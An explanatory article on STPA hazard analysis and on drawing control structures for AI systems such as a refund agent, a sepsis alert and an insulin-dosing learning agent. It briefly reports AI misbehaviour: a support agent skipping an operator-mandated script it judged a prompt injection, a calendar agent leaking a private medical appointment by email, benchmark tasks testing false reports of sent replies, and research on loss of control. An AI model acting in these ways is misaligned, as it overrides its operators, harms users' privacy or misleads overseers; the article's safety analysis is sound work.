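# STPA control structures for AI systems: how they are drawn and kept up to date

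## What STPA is and what the control structure does in it

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), based it on a theory of accidents that she published in 2004. The method treats safety as a control problem. Its central element is the control structure, a model of the system that shows who or what controls what, the commands they give and the information they act on. Engineers in aviation, carmaking and defence have adopted STPA, and since 2025 several research groups have applied it to AI systems.

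### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson named her theory STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) argues for it using several cases, including an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers were told to make the software leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. One day, a sensor registered low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, so the water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

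The sensor, the valves and the software all worked as specified, and a more reliable computer would still have frozen the controls. The plant lacked a rule connecting two of its parts, namely that cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst is. Such rules, which Leveson calls safety constraints, are the basic unit of explanation in STAMP. In this model, an accident happens when the people and machines in charge of a system do not adequately enforce them. Leveson expected software to make accidents of this kind more common, because physical machinery limits how complicated a design can get and code does not. She also separates safety from reliability, because an engineer can state the reliability of a valve on its own, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

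Sometimes the parts belong to different companies. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental firm in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

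Older methods mostly look for component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component could fail and trace the effects. In a fault tree, they start from the accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it, often with a probability for each. Both methods suit machinery whose parts wear out at known rates and affect one another in simple ways. Software does not wear out, and according to Leveson, in most software-related accidents it did exactly what its engineers intended, so she objects to fault trees that contain a box marked "Software Fails". Redundant components, the usual remedy for unreliable hardware, can also cause problems. In the flight tests of one experimental NASA aircraft, every software problem came from the system that managed the redundancy, not from the control software. STAMP treats component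 failure as one of several ways in which control breaks down. Leveson and Thomas, reporting on their own method, say that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison.

### The four steps, with a microwave oven

STPA turns the theory into a four-step procedure. Leveson's 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* demonstrates the method on a power source behind a door, with an automatic controller that cuts the power when someone opens the door. This section uses a simplified microwave oven as a household version of that example. Its power goes off when the door opens and comes back on when the door closes.

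The analysts begin by defining the purpose of the analysis, which is to prevent certain losses. A loss is any outcome that the stakeholders find unacceptable, such as injury, death, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data. For the oven, let the only loss be that someone gets burned. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The oven's hazard is that a person is exposed to the energy source while it is on. A hazard must be something the designers can control. The designers of a chemical plant, for example, can control whether it releases anything poisonous, but not the wind that carries it. The analysts then turn the hazard into a safety constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy. For the oven, the constraint is that the energy source must be off whenever the door is not fully closed. The wording is "not fully closed" because "open"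 would leave out the case in which the controller has no information about the door's position.

The control structure comes next, and it is built from loops that all have the same parts. A controller is a person, team, organisation or piece of software that makes decisions to steer something else, called the controlled process. The controller has a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the state of the controlled process and the surroundings. In software, these beliefs are just stored values. The controller also has a control algorithm, which is how it chooses what to do given those beliefs. In a person, this may be a written procedure or simply judgement. The controller then issues a control action, such as a command or a limit. The controlled process responds, the controller receives feedback about the process's state and updates its process model, and the loop starts again.

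In the oven, the controller is a small computer and the controlled process is the energy source. The controller has two control actions, "power on" and "power off", and gets feedback from a switch at the door. The process model has two entries, one for the door (fully closed, open or partly open, unknown) and one for the power (on, off, unknown). The person who opens and shuts the door also belongs in the structure.

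Real systems stack many such loops. In aviation, air traffic control directs the flight crew, the crew directs the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the physical parts. The automation is therefore both the controller of the brakes and a process controlled by the pilots. By convention, arrows for control actions point down the page and arrows for feedback point up. Leveson's general version runs from the physical process up through company management and regulators to the legislature. An arrow means only that a channel for the command or information exists or will exist. The structure does not guarantee that a pilot will obey an instruction or that a report will be true and arrive on time.

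The third step goes through the control actions one at a time and looks for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a control action that leads to a hazard in a stated context because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. Leveson and Thomas hold that these four categories are provably complete. Applied to the oven, the categories yield a small table, adapted from the one for the door and power source in *Engineering a Safer World*:

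| Control action | Withheld | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power off | The door opens and the power stays on | No hazard | The power goes off too long after the door opens | Does not apply |
| Power on | No hazard | The power comes on while the door is open | The power comes on before the door has fully closed | Does not apply |

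The last column is for continuous actions such as braking, and the oven has none. Whether a control action is unsafe depends on its context. "Power on" is harmless with the door shut, and the designers would not have included a command that was harmful in every context. Which cells are marked "no hazard" depends on the losses chosen at the start. If the owner had counted a cold dinner as a loss, failing to send "power on" would also be a UCA. Each UCA can be inverted to give a constraint on the controller, for instance that it must send "power off" within a set number of milliseconds of the door opening. A UCA stays in the table even if there is a backup device, because STPA is a worst-case method and in the worst case the backup fails too.

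The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which are causal accounts of how a UCA or a hazard could arise. Some scenarios explain why a controller would act wrongly. Others explain why a correct command has no effect, as when the computer sends "power off" and a relay sticks.

The older methods tend to miss scenarios in which every part works as designed but the process model is wrong. For example, the oven's door switch may be designed to close at the first touch of the latch. The controller then records the door as fully closed, and its algorithm correctly sends "power on", so the power is briefly on while the door still has a gap. Replacing the switch with another of the same type would not help, because the switch detects first contact with the latch and the controller needs a signal that the door is fully closed.

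In Leveson's view, accidents, especially those without component failures, most often come from a mismatch between a process model and the real state of the process. The Mars Polar Lander was probably the most expensive of her examples. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs registered a landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, which was expected but missing from the software requirements. The software treated these signals as touchdown and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Human operators make the same mistake. In major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and then relied on an indicator that showed only that power had reached the valve.

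Loss scenarios lead to changes in the design. The oven's maker could fit a switch that closes only when the door is fully shut. A better option, which *Engineering a Safer World* gives for the original example, is to run the circuit through the door itself, so that opening the door breaks the circuit and removes the hazard.

### What a gap in the control structure does to the rest

Steps three and four use the control structure drawn in step two. The analysts fill in the UCA table by examining each control action in the structure, and they write the loss scenarios by tracing its loops. If a control action is missing from the structure, it has no row in the table, so the analysts identify no UCAs for it and derive no constraints from it.

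Suppose the oven's maker later adds a service mode, in which a technician can override the door switch to run tests. The loss, the hazard and the safety constraint don't change, and every cell of the old table is still correct. But the oven now has another controller, the technician, with a new control action, "override", and the table has no place for the case in which the technician returns the oven with the override still on. Rereading the table will not reveal that case, so someone has to redraw the structure first. An analysis based on an outdated structure is therefore outdated too, even though it still looks complete.

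Some mistakes in the drawing are less serious. If analysts label a control action as feedback, they will miss it in step three, but Leveson and Thomas note that they will usually find the same scenarios in step four, when they consider what happens if that feedback is late or missing. Leveson and Thomas also let analysts start from an incomplete structure (one controller, one control action and one controlled process are enough) and fill in the rest as they proceed, working out the missing feedback from each controller's responsibilities. Their list of possible causes in step four includes conflicting commands from other controllers, which might lead an analyst to the technician after all, but only if someone involved in the analysis knows that the service mode exists. In the handbook's chapter on system engineering, Leveson says that planned changes must always go through a hazard analysis.

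### Where the method stands

The free 2018 handbook is still the usual source for how to carry out the steps. Other sources number them differently. The 2011 book covers unsafe control actions and their causes in two steps, and some recent papers list five steps in total.

STPA has had its own standard since 25 March 2025, when the engineering society SAE International issued J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). Its 42 pages cover terminology, steps and expected deliverables. An older companion document, J3187, gives SAE's recommended practices for STPA (2023). *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains that J3307 covers what an analysis requires and J3187 covers how to do it. Vernacchia chairs the task force that wrote both documents. J3307 lists the work products that analysts must document for every sub-step of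 STPA's four steps, including those for the control structure. Companies can use the standard to meet a contract or a regulation, and SAE gives the example of a defence contract that mandates STPA.

The task force took five years to produce SAE J3307. Its members used SAE's existing FMEA standard as their template, and this precedent helped when a committee member objected that the document should be only a recommended practice (Vernacchia, 2025, *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307*).

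In January 2024, a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, published guidance titled *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)*. It recommends STPA for planning and design work by teams, and much less for quick decisions during operations. The panel warns that very small organisations may struggle to do STPA alone. It also lists as a limitation that STPA does not quantify risk, but grants that risk figures for complex systems are often too unreliable to be useful. The panel contradicts itself on nonlinear behaviour, saying that STPA can represent it but also listing it among the things STPA does not address. The limitation is real in at least one sense, because a control structure is not a simulation that can be run to see what happens over time.

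Other standards refer to STPA but are mainly about other subjects. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) names RTCA DO-356A, on the security of aircraft systems, and ISO/PAS 21448, on the dangers that road vehicles can pose even when nothing in them has failed.

That paper and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) are part of the recent work on AI, and both use STPA to study how people could lose control of AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) keeps the four steps and adds LLM agents (large language models set up to take actions) to the list of possible controllers. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from rewards. It argues, however, that steps which map clearly onto engineered components need reinterpreting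 when the controller is a trained neural network.

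## Building a control structure for an AI system, step by step

Some systems, such as a microwave oven, have a control structure that is obvious from a list of their parts. For others, Leveson and Thomas derive the structure from the hazards and leave the feedback until last. The analysts start with a hazard and its safety constraint and ask what must be controlled to prevent the hazard. They name the controllers and assign each one responsibilities, which are the things it must do to uphold the safety constraints. They then work out which control actions each controller needs to meet its responsibilities. Finally, they ask what information each controller needs to choose the right action, and what feedback would keep that information accurate.

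Their worked example is an aircraft's wheel brakes. The hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, so how it slows down is one of the things that must be controlled. Two controllers, the flight crew and an automatic brake controller, share this job. The automatic controller's responsibilities include pulsing the brakes in a skid. To do this, its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, which it can work out from the wheel speeds and a unit that measures the aircraft's own motion. Wheel speed therefore goes into the drawing as feedback. The crew are responsible for switching off the automatic controller if it malfunctions, so the design needs a fault signal that lets them know when to do so.

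Working in this order keeps analysts from treating whatever data is available as feedback. An AI system usually logs a great deal, and an analyst who starts from the logs will draw arrows for whatever they contain. Eclipse's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, which adapts the handbook for software, recommends thinking of feedback as the data a controller needs to perform a control action correctly. If the system is already running, the analysts can derive these needs from the responsibilities, draw only the feedback that exists, and treat any need without an arrow as a finding about the system.

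### Drawing rules

Controllers with more authority are placed higher on the page. Information that is neither a control action nor feedback, such as a message between two controllers of equal rank, runs sideways. Arrows may skip levels. For example, if pilots normally brake through the automation but can work the brakes directly in an emergency, a second arrow runs from the pilots straight to the brakes. Eclipse's *RAFIA STPA Procedure* adds line styles (solid for control actions, dashed for feedback, dotted for everything else) and allows only one arrow of each kind between two boxes. If a controller has five commands for the same process, they share an arrow, and a table lists each command.

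When it is unclear which of two boxes belongs on top, Leveson and Thomas look for purposeful decisions in pursuit of a goal, usually made by someone who supervises the other party and can step in. Being able to trigger a reaction is not enough. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but has no authority over it, so they count the declaration as feedback. By this test, a customer does not control a shop's chatbot. The customer's message sets the chatbot to work and may be worded as an order, but the customer is not responsible for what the shop does, so the message enters the diagram from the side.

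Labels describe functions rather than the hardware or software that performs them. Leveson and Thomas prefer "wheel speed" to "shared bus" and "autobrake controller" to "single board computer". They also warn against labels such as "command", "feedback" or "status" when the analysts know enough to be more specific. For an AI system, this means writing "refund request" instead of the name of a message queue, and naming the agent after its job instead of the AI model it currently uses.

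The lines in the drawing need not match physical connections. A command to a drone may go through a console button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite, but a first drawing can show the whole route as one arrow, which means only that the pilot has some way of sending the command. Nobody can run the drawing as a simulation, partly because it often includes people, for whom no executable model exists. Analysts use it to produce a set of requirements, which they can later use to build executable models of the parts that can be modeled that way.

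An AI agent, like a pilot, may not obey the command that an arrow stands for. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces output from a support agent that followed one of its operator's instructions and ignored another. The agent could refund up to $500 on its own authority, so when a customer on an $899-a-month plan asked for a refund, it passed the case to a billing administrator as required. But it skipped the customer-retention script that the operator had told it to go through first, on the grounds that the instruction looked like a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an AI model). A control structure would show both instructions the same way, as commands from the operator to the agent. It would not show whether the agent was right to skip the script. Leveson and Thomas point out that a controller may sometimes have good reason to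 disregard a command, if following it would lead to a loss.

### Version 1 of a refund agent

This example, including its rules and numbers, is invented. An online shop lets an AI agent pay refunds. Amazon Web Services launched a product of this kind at the start of December 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

The shop's operations team sets a refund limit, the most the agent may pay back on one order, and can suspend the agent. The agent issues refunds to customers' payment accounts, but must wait for a reviewer to approve or reject any refund above $200. This review step follows the recommendation in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* that agents hand high-risk decisions to people. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* mentions large refunds as an example.

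The shop wants to prevent two losses. It could lose money (L-1), or a customer could go without money that the shop owes them (L-2). A retailer that analysed only the first would be tempted to make the agent refuse everything. That has legal risks too. In Australia, a chatbot that tells shoppers they have no right to a remedy can amount to misleading conduct under consumer law, as can one that promises too much, according to Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots*. The hazards and safety constraints are these, with traceability links in brackets:

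- H-1: The shop pays out refund money that it does not owe to the recipient. [L-1]
- H-2: A refund that the shop owes is still unpaid after the promised date. [L-2]
- SC-1: The shop must pay refunds only to customers it owes, and only the sum it owes. [H-1]
- SC-2: The shop must pay every refund it owes by the promised date. [H-2]
- SC-3: If the shop pays money that it does not owe, it must detect this and stop further wrong payments. [H-1]

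SC-3 follows a pattern from the handbook, in which a constraint also covers what must happen once a hazard has occurred. It is the reason that someone needs the power to suspend the agent. The drawing of version 1 looks like this:

```
  Operations team                          Reviewer
     |          ^                          |      ^
     | set      | weekly          approve  |      | refund
     | refund   | refund          or       |      | request
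     | limit,   | totals          reject   |      |
     | suspend  |                 refund   |      |
     | agent    |                          |      |
     v          |                          v      |
  +--------------------------------------------------+
  |                     AI agent                     |<-- customer messages,
  +--------------------------------------------------+    order and return records
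            |                        ^
            | issue refund           | payment status
            v                        |
  +--------------------------------------------------+
  |                 Payment accounts                 |
  +--------------------------------------------------+
```

The operations team and the reviewer both control the agent, and neither controls the other. In the drawing, real approvals come down to the agent from the reviewer, while customers' messages come in from the side. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents in companies, includes a support ticket in which a customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. Because the drawing shows such a claim and a real approval as separate arrows, the analysts can ask what the agent does when it mistakes the claim for an approval.

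A software architecture diagram of the same agent would instead show a chat window, a server, the AI model behind its programming interface, an order database and the payment provider, with lines for the calls between them. Such diagrams tend to omit people or show them as settings. *Guardrails and human review*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, explains how to put a person in charge of a sensitive action such as cancelling an order. The developer sets a property on the function for that action, and the program then pauses at each call to the function until someone approves or rejects it. The property does not specify who that person is, what they know about the order or how long they may take.

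A list of the agent's tools has similar gaps. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to his coworkers, although all three tools work correctly. Doshi and colleagues find the problem by asking what the people affected value, treating loss of privacy as a possible loss and deriving a requirement that such emails leave out private information. They adapt STPA without drawing the controllers, which is manageable for an agent with one user and three tools.

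*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) shows that a function tree, which breaks a system down into the things it has to do, can hide omissions. Its tree for an aircraft has no branch for giving the crew information, and nothing in the other branches reveals the omission. In a control loop, every controller needs information about the state of what it controls, so missing information leaves a visible gap. Engineers still need the architecture diagram later, when they trace how a correct command could get lost in the software.

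The reviewer is a controller like the others in the control structure, so the analysts have to write down what the reviewer must do and know. The following table lists these for version 1.

| Controller and control action | Responsibility | Beliefs that must be true | Feedback in version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations team: set refund limit | R-1: Keep the limit high enough for ordinary refunds and low enough to contain mistakes [SC-1, SC-2] | How large customers' refunds usually are | Weekly refund totals, by size |
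| Operations team: suspend agent | R-2: Stop the agent if it pays money that the shop does not owe [SC-3] | Whether the agent's payments match what the shop owes | Weekly refund totals, by size |
| Reviewer: approve or reject refund | R-3: Decide requests above $200 correctly and in time [SC-1, SC-2] | Whether the shop owes this customer this sum, and since when | Refund request with order, amount, reason and date |
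| AI agent: issue refund | R-4: Pay each refund that the shop owes once, to the right account, within the limit and, above $200, only after approval [SC-1, SC-2] | Whether the shop owes the refund, whether it has already paid, and which account is the customer's | Payment status (order and return records come in from the side) |

The agent also has to know the current limit and the reviewer's decision. These reach it from above, as control actions.

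### Sixteen cells and two unsafe control actions

Four control actions and four types of UCA give 16 cells to examine. Three of the four duration cells do not apply, because issuing a refund, deciding on a request and setting a limit are single acts. An outdated limit that stays in force belongs in the "withheld" column, because the operations team has failed to set a new one. A suspension does have a duration, so the team could lift it before anyone has found the fault, or keep it in place until the shop owes refunds to hundreds of customers. Eclipse asks analysts to give a written reason for every cell they mark as not applicable or safe, so that a reviewer can tell whether they considered the cell or overlooked it.

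The other 13 cells can hold any number of UCAs. "Issue refund" has several in the "given" column, because the command has an amount and a recipient, and either can be wrong. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* includes a task in which the agent must pick the right one of two customer accounts that look alike. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to check every such parameter for values that are too high, too low or in the wrong direction. Eclipse divides the four types into nine, with separate entries for too much and too little, which would turn the 16 cells into 36.

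Each UCA has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to a hazard. Here are two for the refund agent.

- UCA-1: AI agent / provides / issue refund / for an order that the shop has already refunded / [H-1]
- UCA-2: Operations team / does not provide / suspend agent / while the agent is paying customers money that the shop does not owe them / [H-1]

Most mistakes are in the context, which has to describe the real state of the system. "When the agent wrongly believes that the order is still unpaid" would be a bad context for UCA-1 because it gives one cause of the UCA and leaves out the others. The agent might know that the shop has paid and pay again because a customer insists. "Resulting in a loss of money" would be just as bad, because it describes the outcome and omits the circumstances that make the refund unsafe.

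Thomas (2020), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, lists only the first four parts, while his 2024 tutorial also includes the fifth, the link to a hazard. Analysts can use this link to check the earlier steps. Suppose they notice that the agent could send a refund confirmation containing one customer's address to someone else. Neither H-1 nor H-2 covers this, so their list is missing a hazard and probably a loss as well.

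### Reviewing the drawing

Leveson and Thomas give six checks for a finished control structure. Three of them are that labels name functions, that labels are not vague, and that every physical process has at least one controller. Version 1 passes these three if we treat the payment accounts as the physical process.

The fourth check is for conflicts and gaps among the responsibilities, and version 1 has both. Suppose the reviewer approves a $400 refund on the day the operations team lowers the limit to $300. The agent then has an approval and a limit that contradict each other, and neither the team nor the reviewer knows what the other has done. An arrow between them carrying the current limit would help, as would a rule about which instruction prevails. Also, nobody in the structure can change the $200 threshold. If the shop means to keep it fixed, the analysts should record that as an assumption.

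Next, the analysts check that each controller has the control actions its responsibilities require. In version 1, every responsibility has one. The sixth check is whether each controller has the feedback its responsibilities require. Leveson and Thomas make this check optional early in a design, when the feedback may not be known yet, but the refund agent is already issuing refunds to customers, so that exception doesn't apply.

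Under R-2, the operations team must stop the agent if it pays money that the shop does not owe. The team receives only a weekly total, which the agent compiles. If the agent refunds 50 orders twice, the total looks like that of a busy week. The agent's report could also be false. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a gateway refuses to post a support bot's reply, and the task tests for a false report that the reply went out. Thomas takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out its state, and a model of it. The operations team has a goal and a suspend button but no way to find out the state of the payments.

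The missing feedback path runs from the payment accounts to the operations team, bypassing the agent. It should show the refunds actually paid for each order, updated at least daily, so that the team can compare them with the shop's return records. Version 1 still has four control actions and 16 cells after this arrow is added. UCA-2 also stays on the list, because the team could have good payment data and still fail to act on it.

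### How much detail to draw

Thomas advises starting with an abstract drawing and adding detail later. In the handbook's first drawing of an aircraft, the two or three pilots share a box called "flight crew", and a broad command such as "climb" can stand for many buttons and levers. The automatic brake controller is a single box at first, and a later drawing shows two controllers inside it, one for automatic braking and one for the hydraulics.

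A closed box hides every command and piece of information that passes between the things inside it. Thomas's account of the Asiana flight 214 crash gives an example. The Boeing 777's autothrottle had gone into a mode that left the engines at idle. With the autopilot disconnected, it would have left this mode if both pilots had switched off their flight directors, which are guidance displays. The pilot flying called for this and the other pilot answered "okay", but one flight director stayed on, and the pilot flying had no feedback about his colleague's switch. The aircraft came in too low and hit a sea wall. Thomas stresses that the accident had many causes. His drawing separates the two pilots and shows the callouts between them. If it had only a "flight crew" box, there would be no place to show the missing feedback.

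The "AI agent" box in version 1 of the refund agent is an example. The shop could enforce the refund limit by writing it into the AI model's instructions, or by having ordinary code check every payment before it goes out. In the first case, the AI model might not follow the limit, just as the support agent did not follow its script. In the second, a payment above the limit gets through only if the code is wrong or someone bypasses it. Doshi and colleagues argue for the second arrangement, in which something independent of the agent enforces the rules. The drawing of version 1 is the same either way. To show which arrangement the shop uses, the analysts would have to split the box and draw the AI model and the payment check as separate controllers. It is worth splitting a box wherever two of its parts make separate decisions, especially where one part is there to stop the other.

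Opening every box enlarges the table, because each control action adds four cells. Suppose that issuing one refund takes six calls to the payment provider. If the analysts drew each call as a control action, they would have to fill in 24 cells for a single decision, and most would be about the software's internal workings. Eclipse advises against listing every interaction and lets one control action stand for a series of software operations. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reduces an AI company with a coding agent to three controllers. It folds code review, sandboxing and access control into higher-level loops because a full structure would be too dense to work with. Because of this simplification, it presents its results as exploratory.

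Analysts usually discard the abstract drawing once they have a detailed one, according to Rejzek, Björnsdóttir and Krauss (2017), in *Modelling Multiple Levels of Abstraction in Hierarchical Control Structures*. They propose keeping both as views of one underlying model. The same controller may then appear in several diagrams, each with only some of its control actions. This makes it easy to lose sight of the whole, and somebody has to keep the diagrams consistent. They recommend using software for this. Their rules require every element to appear in at least one diagram and analysts to check every control action for UCAs, whichever diagram it is on.

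## AI models as controllers, as controlled processes and as both

The refund agent is both a controller and a controlled process, like any other component in the middle of a hierarchy, including the coding agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. STPA handles this without trouble. An AI component is harder to draw when its place in the hierarchy depends on how people use it. For example, the same software can give advice in one organisation and make decisions in another.

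Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three AI systems and wrote up what they learned as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), which they have since revised. Under PHASE, analysts treat control relationships as dependent on context, so one system may need several control structures. Their 2024 paper, *From Silos to Systems*, gives the example of an assistant that supports a person's decisions until the person's employer requires them to follow its output.

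### Three systems and nine diagrams

The first system, from a hospital in the Netherlands, uses linear regression to estimate the risk that a preterm infant is developing late-onset sepsis, an infection that begins after the first week of life. It is meant to warn clinicians before they suspect the disease themselves. The symptoms resemble those of other conditions in newborns, laboratory tests detect the disease only once it is well advanced, and giving antibiotics on suspicion alone has side effects. When Rismani and colleagues studied the system, it was running in shadow mode, meaning clinicians were not using its output.

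The second is a Canadian research project on the artificial pancreas, a device that injects insulin automatically. The devices in use at the time had no machine learning, but in the project a reinforcement learning agent would set each patient's doses. The third system is a text-to-image demo, which a filmmaker uses to make a storyboard for a client.

Each system has three diagrams, one for each system boundary. A boundary encloses a part of development or use in which a person or software has some control.

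| Diagram | Controllers | Main control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, data | Data collection team, hospital database manager, data processing team | Select records, turn them into a training dataset |
| Sepsis, development | Data scientist or development team | Select the AI model, tune its settings, simulate its use |
| Sepsis, clinical use | Physician, and in one version the alert system | Order a blood culture, diagnose and prescribe, raise an alarm |
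| Insulin, design | Developer | Specify the reward, the training environment and the inputs |
| Insulin, device | Learning agent, pump, glucose monitor | Set dose and time, deliver insulin, monitor glucose |
| Insulin, patient care | Physician, caregiver, artificial pancreas | Prescribe the device, care for the patient, deliver insulin |
| Storyboard, data | Responsible-AI team, product team, automatic filter | Set requirements for the data, design filters, choose thresholds |
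| Storyboard, integration | The same two teams, prompt filter, text-to-image model, image filter | Set limits and thresholds, block prompts or images |
| Storyboard, use | Client, filmmaker, viewer, text-to-image demo, finished video | Give requirements, enter prompts, send a message |

The learning agent in the insulin case has a different position in each of the three diagrams. In the design diagram, the developer controls it. In the care diagram, it is part of a box labelled "artificial pancreas", which is above the patient along with the physician and the caregiver. In the device diagram, the agent is at the top and commands the pump. The patient is at the bottom, with no control action and no direct channel to the agent or the pump, and the agent gets information about them only from the glucose monitor. A patient who feels their blood sugar falling therefore has no way, in this structure,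 to stop the next dose.

In the storyboard case, the filmmaker's prompts are control actions, unlike the messages that customers type to the refund agent. The filmmaker decides what to make, judges the images and answers to the client for the result.

Some entries in the controller column are doubtful. A glucose monitor only measures, and its reading would normally count as feedback to the agent. A finished video makes no decisions. Treating the monitor as a controller does little harm, because the analysis covers a wrong reading either way, as an unsafe control action or as a cause of one. But an analyst who treats every piece of technology as a controller will lose track of who is responsible for what.

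### An alert that turns into a command

Rismani and colleagues draw the clinical use of the sepsis alert in two ways. The sketch below leaves out the other feedback arrows.

```
   Use of the alert is optional         Use of the alert is compulsory

          Physician                              Alert system
         |    |    ^                                  |
         |    |    | alarm                            | alarm
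         |    |    |                                  v
         |    |    Alert system                   Physician
         |    |                                    |     |
         v    v                                    v     v
       Lab   Infant                              Lab   Infant
```

If physicians are allowed to ignore the alert, it is feedback. The physician then performs the only two control actions in the structure: ordering a blood culture from the laboratory, and diagnosing and treating the infant. If the hospital requires physicians to use the alert, the alert system moves to the top of the structure and the alarm becomes a third control action, with its own row in the UCA table. The system could fail to raise an alarm when the risk is high, raise a false one, raise one too late, or raise so many that physicians stop responding.

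An analyst working from the first drawing would probably find the same problems in step four, as missing, wrong or late feedback. The main difference with the second drawing is that the alert system needs responsibilities and the feedback to meet them. Blood culture results are an obvious candidate for that feedback, since without them nothing would show that the alert system's estimates were wrong. The physician also needs a way to object to an alarm they can see is mistaken.

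Neither drawing includes whoever made the rule. Hospital management is on the list of stakeholders but has no box, even though it decides how much authority the regression formula has. A third drawing could put management above the physician, with the rule as its control action, and the analyst could then ask what management learns about false alarms. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) draws wider structures of this kind, which cover both the process in which people use an algorithmic tool and the arrangements meant to keep that process safe. Participants helped map the structure, and the researchers then used their input for a full STPA.

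The wording of the rule also matters. Physicians who must read every alert still decide whether to order a blood culture, while those who must order one at every alarm do not. PHASE does not distinguish between these cases, and refers in one place to physicians who must use the system and in another to users who must follow its outputs. Rismani and colleagues note that patterns of use can also reorder the hierarchy. If physicians on a busy ward order the test after every alarm out of habit, the right-hand drawing describes the ward better than the left-hand one, even if no rule requires the test.

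### Where data, training and evaluation belong

Five of the nine diagrams cover work that happens before anyone uses the system. Rismani and colleagues put the boundaries around stages of work rather than around the AI model because people have control at those stages. Developers choose the data, features and measures of success, but not what the AI model learns from them. The people Rismani and colleagues consulted said they had little insight into what it learns.

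According to PHASE, shared control actions and feedback connect the boundaries, so analysts can trace a hazard from one to the next. The sepsis drawings connect them less fully. The training dataset leaves the data diagram and enters the development diagram as a side input, but the data team also needs feedback in return.

For example, one of the sepsis hazards is that the training data may contain features recorded only because a physician already suspected sepsis. An AI model trained on them could do well in evaluation but then, on the ward, alert mostly for infants whose physicians were already worried. The data team may never find out unless the control structure includes feedback to it from development or clinical use. Rismani and colleagues found this kind of feedback missing across their cases. Developers often work with datasets that another group collected and processed earlier,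 and the two groups have no channel between them.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning in them, most often autonomous road vehicles. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process as well as operation. Qi and colleagues propose a variant called DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing data, training and evaluation. Their example is an emergency braking system for cars that uses reinforcement learning. They start from an earlier STPA of emergency braking, whose structure consists of sensors, a controller and actuators. They then add the developer as a controller, so that an incomplete reward function and a wrong training setting become unsafe control actions (UCAs), neither of which the earlier structure covered.

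DeepSTPA also goes in the other direction, into the layers of the neural network, which is less convincing. One of its UCAs is that a convolutional layer, which extracts features from an image, uses too large a window and so loses information. But a developer chose the window size, not the layer, so the problem fits better as a loss scenario, a reason why the braking system gives the wrong command. Qi and colleagues rate their own method as slower, costlier and harder to do than ordinary STPA, but as comprehensive rather than partial at finding hazards. They concede that this last result is unsurprising, since a structure with more control actions yields more UCAs.

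### Beliefs and rules inside learned weights

In a microwave oven, the process model is a few stored values and the control algorithm is the code that acts on them. An analyst can still separate the two in the sepsis alert, where the estimate of the infant's risk belongs to the process model and the rule that turns a high estimate into an alarm is the control algorithm. In a reinforcement learning agent, a single network turns observations directly into actions, and nobody can say which of its weights hold the process model and which hold the control algorithm.

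Rismani and colleagues treat the insulin agent's map of its environment as its process model and its reward model as its control algorithm. Calling the reward model the control algorithm is questionable, because the reward scores the agent's actions during learning but the learned policy picks the dose. An agent can learn a bad policy from a well-designed reward, and an analyst who inspected only the reward would miss the problem. Steve Barrett and colleagues, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, define an AI controller's process model as the understanding of the controlled process that it has acquired in training. This definition is closer to the handbook's meaning, but it gives an analyst no way to find out what that understanding contains.

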